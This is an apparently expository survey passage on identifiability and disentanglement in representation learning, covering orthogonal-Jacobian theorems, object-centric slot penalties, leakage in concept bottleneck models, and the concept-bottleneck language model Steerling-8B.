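To test this explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained the same β-VAE but allowed correlated noise, which should remove the effect. They measured how far each decoder's columns were from orthogonal, with zero as the ideal, and scored disentanglement with a variant of the mutual information gap.

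| | β-VAE | β-VAE with correlated noise | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, distance from orthogonality | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| dSprites, disentanglement | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Linear synthetic data, distance | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Linear synthetic data, disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Nonlinear synthetic data, distance | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Nonlinear synthetic data, disentanglement | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

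With correlated noise, the β-VAE's columns are about as far from orthogonal as those of an autoencoder without a bottleneck. This is good causal evidence that uncorrelated noise aligns the latents, and it supports Burgess and colleagues' earlier hypothesis. However, this effect explains only part of β-VAE's success. On dSprites, the disentanglement score is only 0.33 even with the usual noise.

As in the linear example with equal variances, the mechanism cannot determine the axes when two latents, scaled to match the prior, change the image equally strongly and in orthogonal directions. For the squares, this happens when position varies $\sqrt2$ times as much as size.

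### A theorem without independent factors

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, claim that orthogonal effects make a general nonlinear model identifiable, even if its factors are correlated. Their theorem compares two models that produce exactly the same distribution of data. It concludes that the latents are the same up to order and a separate increasing or decreasing transformation of each. Both models must meet these conditions:

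- The decoder is noise-free and invertible. It is also real-analytic, so a power series describes it around every point.
- The possible latent values form one connected region without holes.
- The decoder stays regular at the extremes. If one replaces each latent by its percentile, the decoder must extend smoothly to 0 and 1, and every latent must still have an effect there. (The theorem allows a prior rotation that leaves the latents' distribution unchanged.)
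- The Jacobian's columns are orthogonal everywhere.
- The rotation between the two models' sets of columns has no "purely joint variation", a condition explained below.
- The latents are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Alternatively, they may be dependent, but then they must be bounded and every combination of their values must be possible.

The last condition rules out the mixtures that orthogonality allows. Suppose position $u = p$ and rescaled size $v = \sqrt2\,(r-r_0)$ both range from −1 to 1. The possible pairs fill a square. Rotating by 45 degrees gives new latents $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, which also have orthogonal columns, but their possible pairs fill a diamond. When the first new latent is at its maximum of $\sqrt2$, the second must be zero. Stretching or squeezing each axis separately cannot fill the missing corners, so the rotated pair fails the condition. Position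 and size pass it even if large squares rarely appear on the right, as long as they can appear there.

Karsten Roth's penalty uses the same condition on combinations, but that condition is not enough by itself. Simon and colleagues combine it with orthogonality, which restricts the decoder.

### The condition on joint variation

The condition on joint variation is harder to justify. Suppose two decoders produce the same images. At each image, scaling the columns of both Jacobians to unit length gives two sets of perpendicular axes. Let $R(u)$ be the rotation (possibly with a reflection) from one set to the other. Simon and colleagues require that if all derivatives of $R$ with respect to single latents vanish at a point, all mixed derivatives vanish there too. They reason that an effect that appears only when several factors change together would belong to none of them.

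The proof depends on this condition at a crucial step:

1. Rescale both sets of latents to fill a unit cube. The map from one cube to the other takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
2. Orthogonality then forces $R$ to be a signed permutation along every edge. Signed permutations cannot change gradually, so $R$ is constant there.
3. At a corner, all derivatives with respect to single latents are therefore zero. By the joint-variation condition, the mixed derivatives are zero too.
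4. A real-analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at one point is constant. So $R$ is the same signed permutation everywhere, and each latent of one model depends on a single latent of the other.

Without the condition, the theorem for dependent factors is false. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ fill the unit square, set $S(t) = t^2/2 - t^3/3$, and define

$$v_1 = u_1 + u_1(1-u_1)\,S(u_2), \qquad v_2 = u_2 - u_2(1-u_2)\,S(u_1).$$

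The new latents also fill the unit square, and each depends on both of the old ones. Since $\partial v_1/\partial u_1$ and $\partial v_2/\partial u_2$ are positive, the Nash embedding theorem guarantees that, with enough outputs, there is a decoder whose columns for $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal and have these derivatives as their squared lengths. A short calculation shows that its columns for $v_1$ and $v_2$ are also orthogonal. Both descriptions therefore generate the same data, have orthogonal columns and allow every combination of latent values, but each latent in one depends on both latents in the other. The rotation between them is zero along all four edges of the square and nonzero inside it, which the extra condition forbids.

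The condition applies to pairs of decoders, so inspecting a single decoder cannot verify it. A model class that satisfies it can contain either description in this example but not both, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. The theorem follows from its assumptions, but this assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

### Unbounded factors

Simon and colleagues allow independent factors to have an unbounded range, but their condition at the extremes requires the output to approach a finite limit as a factor goes to infinity. A decoder can output the percentile of a Gaussian factor, but not the factor itself, because that output would grow without limit. The theorem therefore excludes ordinary linear mixing of unbounded factors, which linear ICA handles, although they describe the result as a nonlinear generalisation of ICA.

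The same condition also rules out a case that the rule about Gaussian factors does not exclude on its own. Any rotation of two independent Gaussian factors leaves them independent. Replacing each factor with its percentile makes both non-Gaussian, but the columns stay orthogonal and the rotation is still possible. The condition excludes this case because the decoder has to turn percentiles back into Gaussian values, which are unbounded.

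Dependent factors must have bounded ranges. If height and foot length are correlated Gaussians, every combination of the two is possible, but so is every combination of their sum and difference. In both cases the possible values fill the whole plane, which has no corners to show where the axes lie. Bounded ranges create corners, but the theorem assumes unlimited data, and a real training set may contain very few examples near the corners. The stronger the correlation, the rarer those examples are.

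### Tests with normalizing flows

Simon and colleagues tested their result with *normalizing flows*, invertible networks that calculate the exact probability of each data point. They generated data from three, six or nine factors, with independent or dependent values, using both conformal decoders and more general ones with orthogonal columns. They trained flows with and without the IMA penalty, 30 times for each combination, for a total of 720 models. All fitted the data about equally well, so the penalty did not visibly worsen the fit.

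The flows consistently failed to recover the factors without the penalty. Adding it improved recovery substantially, and results were comparable for dependent and independent factors. The next table shows averages for six independent factors. Its first row is the average correlation between matched latents and factors.

| | Flow | Flow with IMA penalty | VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with factors | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
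| DCI disentanglement | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

An ordinary flow also favours independent latents, since it maps the data to a distribution with independent coordinates, so its low scores are further evidence that independence is not enough. The VAE's intermediate scores are consistent with its noise encouraging orthogonal columns only indirectly.

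These tests favour the theorem because Simon and colleagues built every true decoder to have orthogonal columns. They also added a loss that keeps points near the boundary inside the expected range, which requires some prior knowledge of that range. Without this loss, training more often stopped at solutions where the latent region had folded onto itself. Recovery was worse with nine factors, where the penalty is harder to satisfy everywhere. Each training step computes the full Jacobian, which requires too much computation for images.

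Their image experiment therefore takes the opposite approach, removing the preference for orthogonal columns from a β-VAE. They replaced its uncorrelated Gaussian noise with a flexible distribution and trained with ten seeds. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The result agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' test, but the experiment is less controlled because a flexible distribution can change more than the correlation of the noise. On dSprites, Kim and Mnih's score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds.

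### Does this refute the impossibility theorem?

Simon and colleagues write that their result challenges the accepted view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. However, it does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows any decoder. The theorem's entangling map generally produces a decoder whose Jacobian columns are not orthogonal, and Simon and colleagues exclude such decoders in advance. This restriction is an inductive bias of the kind that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary.

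The bias helps only if the factors people care about have orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor rather than a property to check in a dataset. But a brighter lamp and a lighter wall paint both brighten the same pixels, so their effects are not orthogonal. A model that satisfies the theorem therefore cannot use lamp brightness and paint lightness as its latents, even if it learns the same latents from every seed.

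### Slots for whole objects

A picture of several objects calls for blocks of latents, with one block for each object. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Jack Brady and colleagues proposed that each pixel should depend on at most one slot. Their penalty, the compositional contrast, is

$$C_{\text{comp}} = \sum_{n}\sum_{i<j}\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_i}\right\|\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}\right\|,$$

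where $n$ runs over the outputs and $z_i$ is now a whole slot. A pixel adds to the penalty only if at least two slots affect it. This is stricter than orthogonality, which also allows positive and negative overlaps to cancel, as they do for the white square's position and size.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) generalises the resulting identifiability theorem. If the true slots affect separate pixels, and the learned slots do too, then each learned slot corresponds to one true slot. The latents inside a slot may still mix, so this identifies objects but not their individual properties. The theorem does not rely on independent latents, so it still holds when objects are correlated.

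The theorem also requires that no true slot can be split into parts that affect separate pixels. A white square meets this requirement because moving its left or right edge also changes its top and bottom edges. A bar of fixed height does not, because one latent could control its left edge and another its right edge without affecting any of the same pixels. With two such bars, a model could put both left edges in one slot and both right edges in another, and the penalty would still be zero.

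### Weaker conditions on overlap

Real objects overlap and cast shadows on one another, so Matthes and colleagues set out a family of criteria that allow more interaction. They call this kind of independence *mechanistic*.

| Type | Requirement | When it fails in images |
|---|---|---|
| D | Different slots affect separate outputs | Shadows, reflections, transparency or partial occlusion |
| M | The outputs affected by one latent do not contain all those affected by a latent in another slot | An object visible only through its reflection |
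| S | The Jacobian has fewer nonzero entries with the true slots than with any mixture of them | Possible only with more than half the affected pixels shared, for slots of one latent |
| $\mathrm{H}_2$ | The output is a sum of separate contributions from the slots | Most shadows, reflections and partial occlusion |
| $\mathrm{H}_n$, $n>2$ | Mixed derivatives of order $n$ between slots are zero | Interactions that are too complex for the chosen $n$ |

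Type D implies all the others. The weaker types need further conditions to guarantee recovery. For example, type M also needs the learned Jacobian to have no more nonzero entries than the true one, which suggests penalising the number of nonzero entries.

Matthes and colleagues also list orthogonality as a constraint ("type O"), but it does not identify the factors without an assumption about the latents' distribution. Without one, the latents are determined only up to an affine map, even if the decoder preserves all small distances. Simon and colleagues assume that the latents either are independent or have a bounded range in which every combination of values occurs.

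The white square's position and size satisfy only type O. Both affect the left and right edges, so type D fails. Size also affects every edge that position affects, so type M fails. Counted in edges, position has two nonzero entries and size has four. Position and the right edge have only two and three, so the sparsest choice mixes the factors and type S fails. The effects of position and size are also not additive, because whether a pixel on the right is white depends on both. Criteria that work well for separate objects can therefore be wrong for the properties of a single object.

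Compositional contrast is easier to compute than the sparsity gap in type S, so Matthes and colleagues tested it as a substitute. They trained autoencoders with two, three or five slots on synthetic data, with five seeds and different amounts of overlap between the outputs that the slots affect. Compositional contrast was a reliable substitute when the overlap was small. As the overlap grew, training more often ended in a poor local minimum, so a good solution may exist that training fails to find.

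Brady and colleagues' later paper, *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024), also relaxes the ban on shared pixels. Its principle is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. Matthes and colleagues treat this as type $\mathrm{H}_n$. With $n = 2$, it allows two semi-transparent objects whose colours add, but not one object hiding another. Tripod's interaction penalty also targets mixed second derivatives, but between single latents instead of slots.

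Higher derivatives take too much computation to use in practice, so Brady and colleagues use two indirect penalties in a VAE with a Transformer decoder. For each part of the image, the decoder uses attention weights to determine how much each slot contributes. One penalty discourages a part of the image from attending to several slots at once. The other is the usual KL term, which discourages a slot from storing information about objects that other slots already describe. Attention weights are only a proxy for the derivatives in the theory, so a low attention penalty does not establish that the conditions for identifiability hold.

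## Concept bottleneck models with an information penalty

Constraints on the decoder can separate factors but don't determine which latent represents which factor, so someone who wants a latent for "black wings" still has to search for it after training. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid this search by using labels for *concepts*, which are factors that people have named. In a dataset of birds, for example, each image comes with its species and yes-or-no labels for concepts such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". The encoder has one latent for each concept and learns to predict the concept from that latent. A second network, the label predictor, predicts the species from the latents alone.

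If $z_j$ is the latent for concept $c_j$ and $y$ is the answer, training both networks jointly minimises

$$-\log q(y|z) - \beta\sum_j \log q(c_j|z_j),$$

where β is the weight of the concept predictions. The usual model converts $z_j$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z_j})$. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first and then stays fixed while the label predictor learns. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels instead of the encoder's output.

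The design allows *interventions*. If the model wrongly predicts black wings, a user can correct that concept, and the label predictor then recomputes the label. This makes sense only if the latent for black wings contains nothing else, because the correction overwrites everything in it.

### Why this is not an information bottleneck

The concept term requires each latent to contain enough information to predict its concept, but it does not limit what else the latent contains. Suppose the concept is "the white square is in the right half", and latents of 3 and 3.8 give it probabilities of 95% and 98%. The encoder could output 3.8 for large squares on the right and 3 for small ones, and the label predictor could then infer the size from the latent. The concept loss would hardly change, since it is only about 0.03 nats lower at 3.8 than at 3. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in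 *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in the worst case a single latent could encode the whole image.

*Leakage* is information in a concept's latent that is not about that concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The task was to classify digits as odd or even, with both classes equally common, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The images contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false. A label predictor that received the true concept labels could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%. When it received the encoder's predicted concept probabilities instead, it reached 69%.

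Training did not reward the encoder for storing parity, because Mahinpei and colleagues trained it on the concepts before introducing the parity task. They attribute the leak to the predicted probabilities, which depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, fours and other digits, and so contain information about where the image lies among the data. The output for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Since every concept label was "no", a perfectly trained encoder would have given the same output for every image. The leak therefore came from variation that training had not removed, which fits their finding that the size of the leak depends on the architecture and the training settings.

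Joint training further encourages leakage. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent Gaussian numbers. The concepts were whether each number is positive, and the task was to decide whether at least two of them are. They scored models by AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. A model given only two of the concepts can reach 0.875, because the two differ in half of all cases, and the answer then depends on the third. A jointly trained model with labels and latents for only two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its latents predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

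Adding a third, unlabelled latent was not a reliable fix, because it did not consistently learn the missing concept. Decorrelating the latents also failed, because it removes only linear dependence. Rounding concept predictions to yes or no is not a complete solution either, because many rounded concepts together can still reveal a lot about an image.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, and others distinguish two forms of leakage:

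- *Inter-concept leakage*: a latent reveals more about another concept than its own concept's label does, $I(z_j;c_k) > I(c_j;c_k)$.
- *Task leakage*: a latent reveals more about the answer than its concept's label does, $I(z_j;y) > I(c_j;y)$.

Both definitions allow for concepts that are correlated in the data. Exact values are hard to compute for continuous latents, so many studies use the oracle impurity score, which compares how well the latents predict one another's concepts with how well the true labels predict one another.

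### The minimal concept bottleneck model

Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the loss, so that each latent must also be predictable from its concept:

$$-\log q(y|z) - \beta\sum_j\log q(c_j|z_j) + \gamma\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j)\big).$$

The aim of this term is to remove any information about the image that remains in $z_j$ once the concept is known, which is the conditional mutual information $I(z_j;x|c_j)$. The encoder receives only the image, so

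$$I(z_j;x|c_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z_j|x)}{p(z_j|c_j)}\right].$$

The denominator is the average of the encoder's distributions over all images with the same concept value, which is impractical to compute. Multiplying and dividing by a simpler distribution $q(z_j|c_j)$ gives

$$I(z_j;x|c_j) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j|x)\|q(z_j|c_j)\big) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j|c_j)\|q(z_j|c_j)\big).$$

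The subtracted quantity cannot be negative, so the third term of the loss is an upper limit on the leaked information.

Almudévar and colleagues use Gaussians with variance one for both distributions. The encoder's has mean $f_j(x)$, and the other has a target value $g(c_j)$ as its mean, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The KL divergence is then

$$\tfrac12\big(f_j(x)-g(c_j)\big)^2.$$

If the concept is present and the encoder outputs 3.8, the penalty is $\tfrac12(0.8)^2 = 0.32$ nats. After the noise is added, the latent is positive more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.87% for an output of 3, so the extra 0.8 barely helps predict the concept. The encoder could use deviations from 3 to convey something else, such as size. If it output 3.8 for large squares and 2.2 for small ones, the average penalty would be 0.32 nats, but because of the noise the latent would convey less than 0.25 nats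 about size.

The distribution $q(z_j|c_j)$ acts as a conditional prior like the one in iVAE, so the term does not penalise information about the concept itself. It also does not require concepts to be independent, so height and foot length could each have a clean latent.

If the penalty reached zero, every seed would give the same latents: 3 or −3, depending on the concept, plus standard noise. Even their order and sign would be fixed. This is a strong form of identifiability, but it covers only the labelled concepts and comes from the labels and targets. (An appendix describes a small learned network in place of the fixed targets, which would leave the sign and scale open.)

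### What removing leakage costs

To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left out concepts that help with the task. On Shapes3D, for example, the task was to identify the object's shape. The concepts were its size and colour, and the floor and wall colours were relevant to the task but unlabelled. One classifier predicted each omitted factor from the true concept labels, and another predicted it from the labels and the latents. Leakage in the next table is the reduction in uncertainty from adding the latents, as a percentage of the factor's entropy. The natural-image datasets are CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), CUB (birds) and AwA2 (animals).

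| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, minimal, weak penalty | Leakage, minimal, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal, weak | Task accuracy, minimal, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
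| AwA2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

A strong penalty eliminates the measured leakage on MPI3D and Shapes3D but removes only about a twentieth of it on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on more varied data. Accuracy falls most where the concepts are least informative about the answer. An object's size and colour hardly determine its shape, so an accuracy of 30% on Shapes3D is close to what the concepts can support. Two other models that base their answers on yes-or-no concept values also score 29.7% there.

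The leakage measure misses some leaked information. With the weak penalty (γ = 1), the minimal model still identifies every shape on Shapes3D, although its measured leakage is only 2.5%. Its latents must contain the shape, which is not a concept, but the measure covers only the floor and wall colours. In theory, this penalty should be enough to make leakage pointless, because leaked information can reduce the task loss by no more than it adds to the penalty. The shape may still be readable because the accuracy test uses latents without noise, where even tiny deviations from the targets can be detected.

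The results are clearer for factors that are irrelevant to the task. The ordinary model kept 20.6% of the information about orientation on Shapes3D and 7.4% of the information about vertical position on MPI3D, while the minimal model kept none at any penalty strength. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%, on CUB with the strong penalty and stayed at 84.8% on CIFAR-10.

Almudévar and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with true ones, starting with the least certain. Correcting many concepts sometimes made the ordinary model worse, as would happen if the corrections also erased leaked information that the label predictor relied on. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections. On AwA2, where all models leaked little, the methods performed almost identically.

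Choosing γ is harder in practice, because nobody can measure leakage about an unlabelled factor. The oracle impurity score needs only the concept labels, and its rank correlation with the measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets, so it is a usable but imprecise substitute.

### Penalising all information about the image

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the total information that the concept latents carry about the image. If the image determines the concept, this total has two parts:

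$$I(x;z_j) = I(c_j;z_j) + I(x;z_j|c_j).$$

The minimal model penalises only the leakage. Galliamov and colleagues also penalise the information that the latent is supposed to contain. Perfectly recording a concept present in half the images takes 0.69 nats, which adds 0.35 nats to the loss at their setting of β = 0.5, while the other terms reward the model for keeping that information.

The penalty has two versions, one based on a bound and the other on a direct estimate of the mutual information. The table shows task accuracy with and without the second version. ProbCBM predicts a distribution for each concept, IntCEM represents each concept by a vector and trains with interventions, and AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another. The aPY dataset contains photographs of objects and animals.

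| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, joint training | 70.8 → 72.6 | 87.6 → 87.4 | 79.7 → 86.0 |
| Ordinary, independent training | 63.9 → 64.6 | 85.2 → 85.3 | 79.2 → 84.8 |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 → 73.4 | 88.0 → 88.3 | 86.3 → 86.8 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.3 | 88.4 → 88.6 | 86.9 → 87.7 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 → 77.4 | 88.4 → 87.9 | 87.3 → 87.9 |

Both versions of the penalty raised accuracy on CUB for every model. On AwA2 the results were mixed, and the bound-based version lowered accuracy for four of the seven models tested. On aPY, some penalised models beat the 86.6% accuracy of a network trained only for accuracy, but IntCEM and AR-CBM also did so without the penalty.

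These gains are consistent with the accuracy losses in the minimal model's experiments. Almudévar and colleagues withheld concepts that the task required, so a model without leakage had to lose accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues withheld concepts only in their leakage tests. In those tests, the penalty reduced the jointly trained model's oracle impurity score on CUB from 4.69 to 2.00 when all concepts were present, and from 16.29 to 13.23 when the most predictive half were removed. Removing concepts increased leakage much more than the penalty reduced it.

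It is less certain that compression caused the improvement. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary concept bottleneck models carried less information about the image than their penalised counterparts, even though the penalty is meant to reduce that information. They suggest that the ordinary models compress too indiscriminately and lose useful information. But the penalised models also use a somewhat different, probabilistic encoder, which could account for some of the gain. A comparison of six penalty strengths was inconclusive.

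The intervention results on CUB are hard to reconcile. Galliamov and colleagues report that the penalised models' accuracy rises steadily as more concepts are corrected. Yet the penalised joint model's accuracy is roughly 73% with no corrections and averages about 65% over all numbers of corrections. A steady rise and an average below the starting accuracy cannot both be true of the same training run. The penalty probably still helps, since the ordinary model's average is lower, at 54%.

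### Should leakage be removed?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when the concepts are incomplete, as they usually are. If nobody has labelled "scales", for example, a model restricted to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. The missing information is $I(y;x|c)$, what the image reveals about the answer beyond the concept labels, and an accurate model has to encode it somewhere.

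The argument applies only to some kinds of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if each concept's representation divides into a part for the concept and a residual. The residuals must supply the missing information about the answer, and the concept's own contribution must stay in the concept's part, so that an intervention can change that part without erasing the residual. Leakage is not benign if the extra information is hidden in a single number, because correcting the concept overwrites that number.

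To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a task loss computed with the true labels in place of all predicted concepts. Since the concepts are already supplied, the model can lower this loss only by storing other useful information in the residual. The paper proves that minimising this loss maximises the residual's information about the answer, given the concepts. But the proof assumes that an intervention replaces exactly the concept's part of the representation. The claim that training will produce this division between concept and residual rests on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

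The main experiment used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A concept bottleneck model with independent training, which leaks very little, reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled latents and the new loss reached 73.3%. It predicted the concepts about equally well (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%) and also did better under interventions. Without the new loss, a hybrid of this size hardly responded to corrections. When all 112 concepts were available, correcting concepts improved every leaky model, though some only slightly, so leakage alone does not make interventions useless.

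Espinosa Zarlenga also checked which latents had the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models from different seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. The hybrid appears to use the labelled concepts much as the model without leakage does.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and correctable, but weaker evidence that it is equally interpretable. A reader who sees five large weights learns little about the combined influence of the 500 unlabelled latents, which provide most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong, because such a model computes its answer from the concepts alone,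 so they explain its prediction completely even when the prediction is wrong. The new loss also had an advantage in the intervention tests, because its weight was chosen to give the best intervention results on validation data. The experiments did not include the minimal model.

Safety is another argument for a strict bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make interventions much less effective when the data change and can help a model exploit accidental correlations, but regards such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. A critic can answer that a bottleneck is valuable because it limits these shortcuts. If a hybrid model recognises a bird by its background, correcting the labelled concepts may not stop it from doing so.

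Part of the disagreement is about what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the 500 unlabelled latents as leakage, but the narrower definition excludes them because they are separate from the concepts' own latents. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a latent for unlabelled factors while keeping the concept latents clean, and Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck, also includes unlabelled concepts. Such a design could keep the accuracy without obscuring what each labelled latent means. It would still have to prevent the extra latents from duplicating the labelled concepts, as the unlabelled latent that Mahinpei and colleagues added to their three-number model sometimes did.

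## Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck

Language models can also combine latents for labelled concepts with separate latents for everything else. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters and attributes part of every prediction to 33,732 labelled concepts. They work at Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup. The company's release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

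Steerling-8B is trained to predict randomly masked tokens, whereas most language models are trained to predict the next token. It processes text in blocks of 64 tokens, using context from the whole current block and all earlier blocks.

### From hidden state to word scores

For each position in the text, the network computes a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model turns its hidden state directly into a score for every token $y$ in the vocabulary, $\ell_y = W_y\cdot h$, where $W_y$ is a list of learned weights. A token with a higher score has a higher probability.

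Steerling-8B inserts a concept module before this last step. One small network, the known head, gives each labelled concept an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Another, the unknown head, gives activations $u_j$ to 101,196 unlabelled concepts. Every concept also has a learned direction of 4,096 numbers, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The module then computes

$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u,$$

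where $\varepsilon$ is a residual for whatever the concepts miss. It passes on the sum of the three parts, so every token's score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = W_y\cdot\hat k \;+\; W_y\cdot\hat u \;+\; W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

As a small example, let $h = (2, 1)$ and $\hat u = (0.1, 0.7)$. The only known concept is "sport", with direction $(2, 0)$, and the token "goal" has weights $(1, 1)$.

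| Activation of "sport" | Known part | Unknown part | Residual | Score of "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The residual is defined as whatever remains of $h$, so if the known head fails to detect sport, the residual makes up the difference and the score stays the same. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the state passed on equals $h$ exactly. They correctly call the split of the scores exact, but any other division of $h$ into three parts would also give an exact split. In normal use, the module therefore describes the hidden state without restricting it. An activation affects the output only if someone edits it while keeping the residual fixed. Changing "sport" from 0.9 to zero in this way would lower the score of "goal" by 1.8.

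This lends some support to an objection in a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, that training on labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts do not affect its decisions. Training partly counteracts this by randomly setting values in the residual to zero (dropout), so that predictions have to rely more on the concepts. The dropout rate was 10% in the main training run and 30% in the shorter mid-training run that followed.

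### Where the labels come from

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a language model's training text, so it built one with a pipeline called Atlas:

1. Atlas splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically 150 to 256 tokens long. Another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tags each chunk with topics, purpose, tone and similar properties, which gives about 14 million distinct tags.
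2. A clustering algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. Atlas discards about 17,000 incoherent groups, has Mistral name the others, and merges near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learns from 2.3 million tagged chunks to assign the resulting concepts, and then labels all 11 billion chunks of training text.

About 33,600 of the labels come from the clusters, and the rest come from fixed lists for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to alignment.

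Mistral also rated how well the labels fit the text, on a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94, so Steerling-8B learned its concepts from fairly noisy labels.

### The four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with a weight of one. The language-modelling loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the set $\mathcal M$ of masked tokens:

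$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal M}\log p(x_t\,|\,\text{masked text}).$$

The concept loss compares the known head's activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the loss first estimates the probability that concept $c$ appears at one or more of the chunk's masked tokens:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{concept}} = -\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^{n}\Big[y_c\log k_c^{\text{chunk}} + (1-y_c)\log\big(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\big)\Big].$$

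Here $y_c$ is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 otherwise. Madsen and colleagues describe the labels as positive-only, meaning that a concept may be present even when its label is missing. Yet the second term penalises the known head whenever it detects a concept that Atlas failed to label.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to represent what the labelled concepts leave out:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal M}\big\|\hat u_t - (h_t - \hat k_t^{\text{GT}})\big\|^2,$$

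where $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is the known part computed from the labels instead of the predicted activations. Even a loss of zero would not make the residual vanish. It would equal $\hat k^{\text{GT}} - \hat k$, the known head's error.

The unknown head cannot reach zero in general, because Guide Labs saves memory by building all 101,196 unknown directions from 256 shared ones. Its output can therefore vary in only 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. In tests with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, sharing directions reduced the concepts' share of the scores from about 90% to 80% but did not harm performance.

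The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(|\mathcal M|-1)}\,\big\|\Psi^\top\Phi\big\|_F^2.$$

The rows of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ for each masked token, minus their averages, and $d$ is 4,096. The squared norm is the sum of the squared entries, so the loss is zero when every coordinate of $\hat k$ is uncorrelated with every coordinate of $\hat u$.

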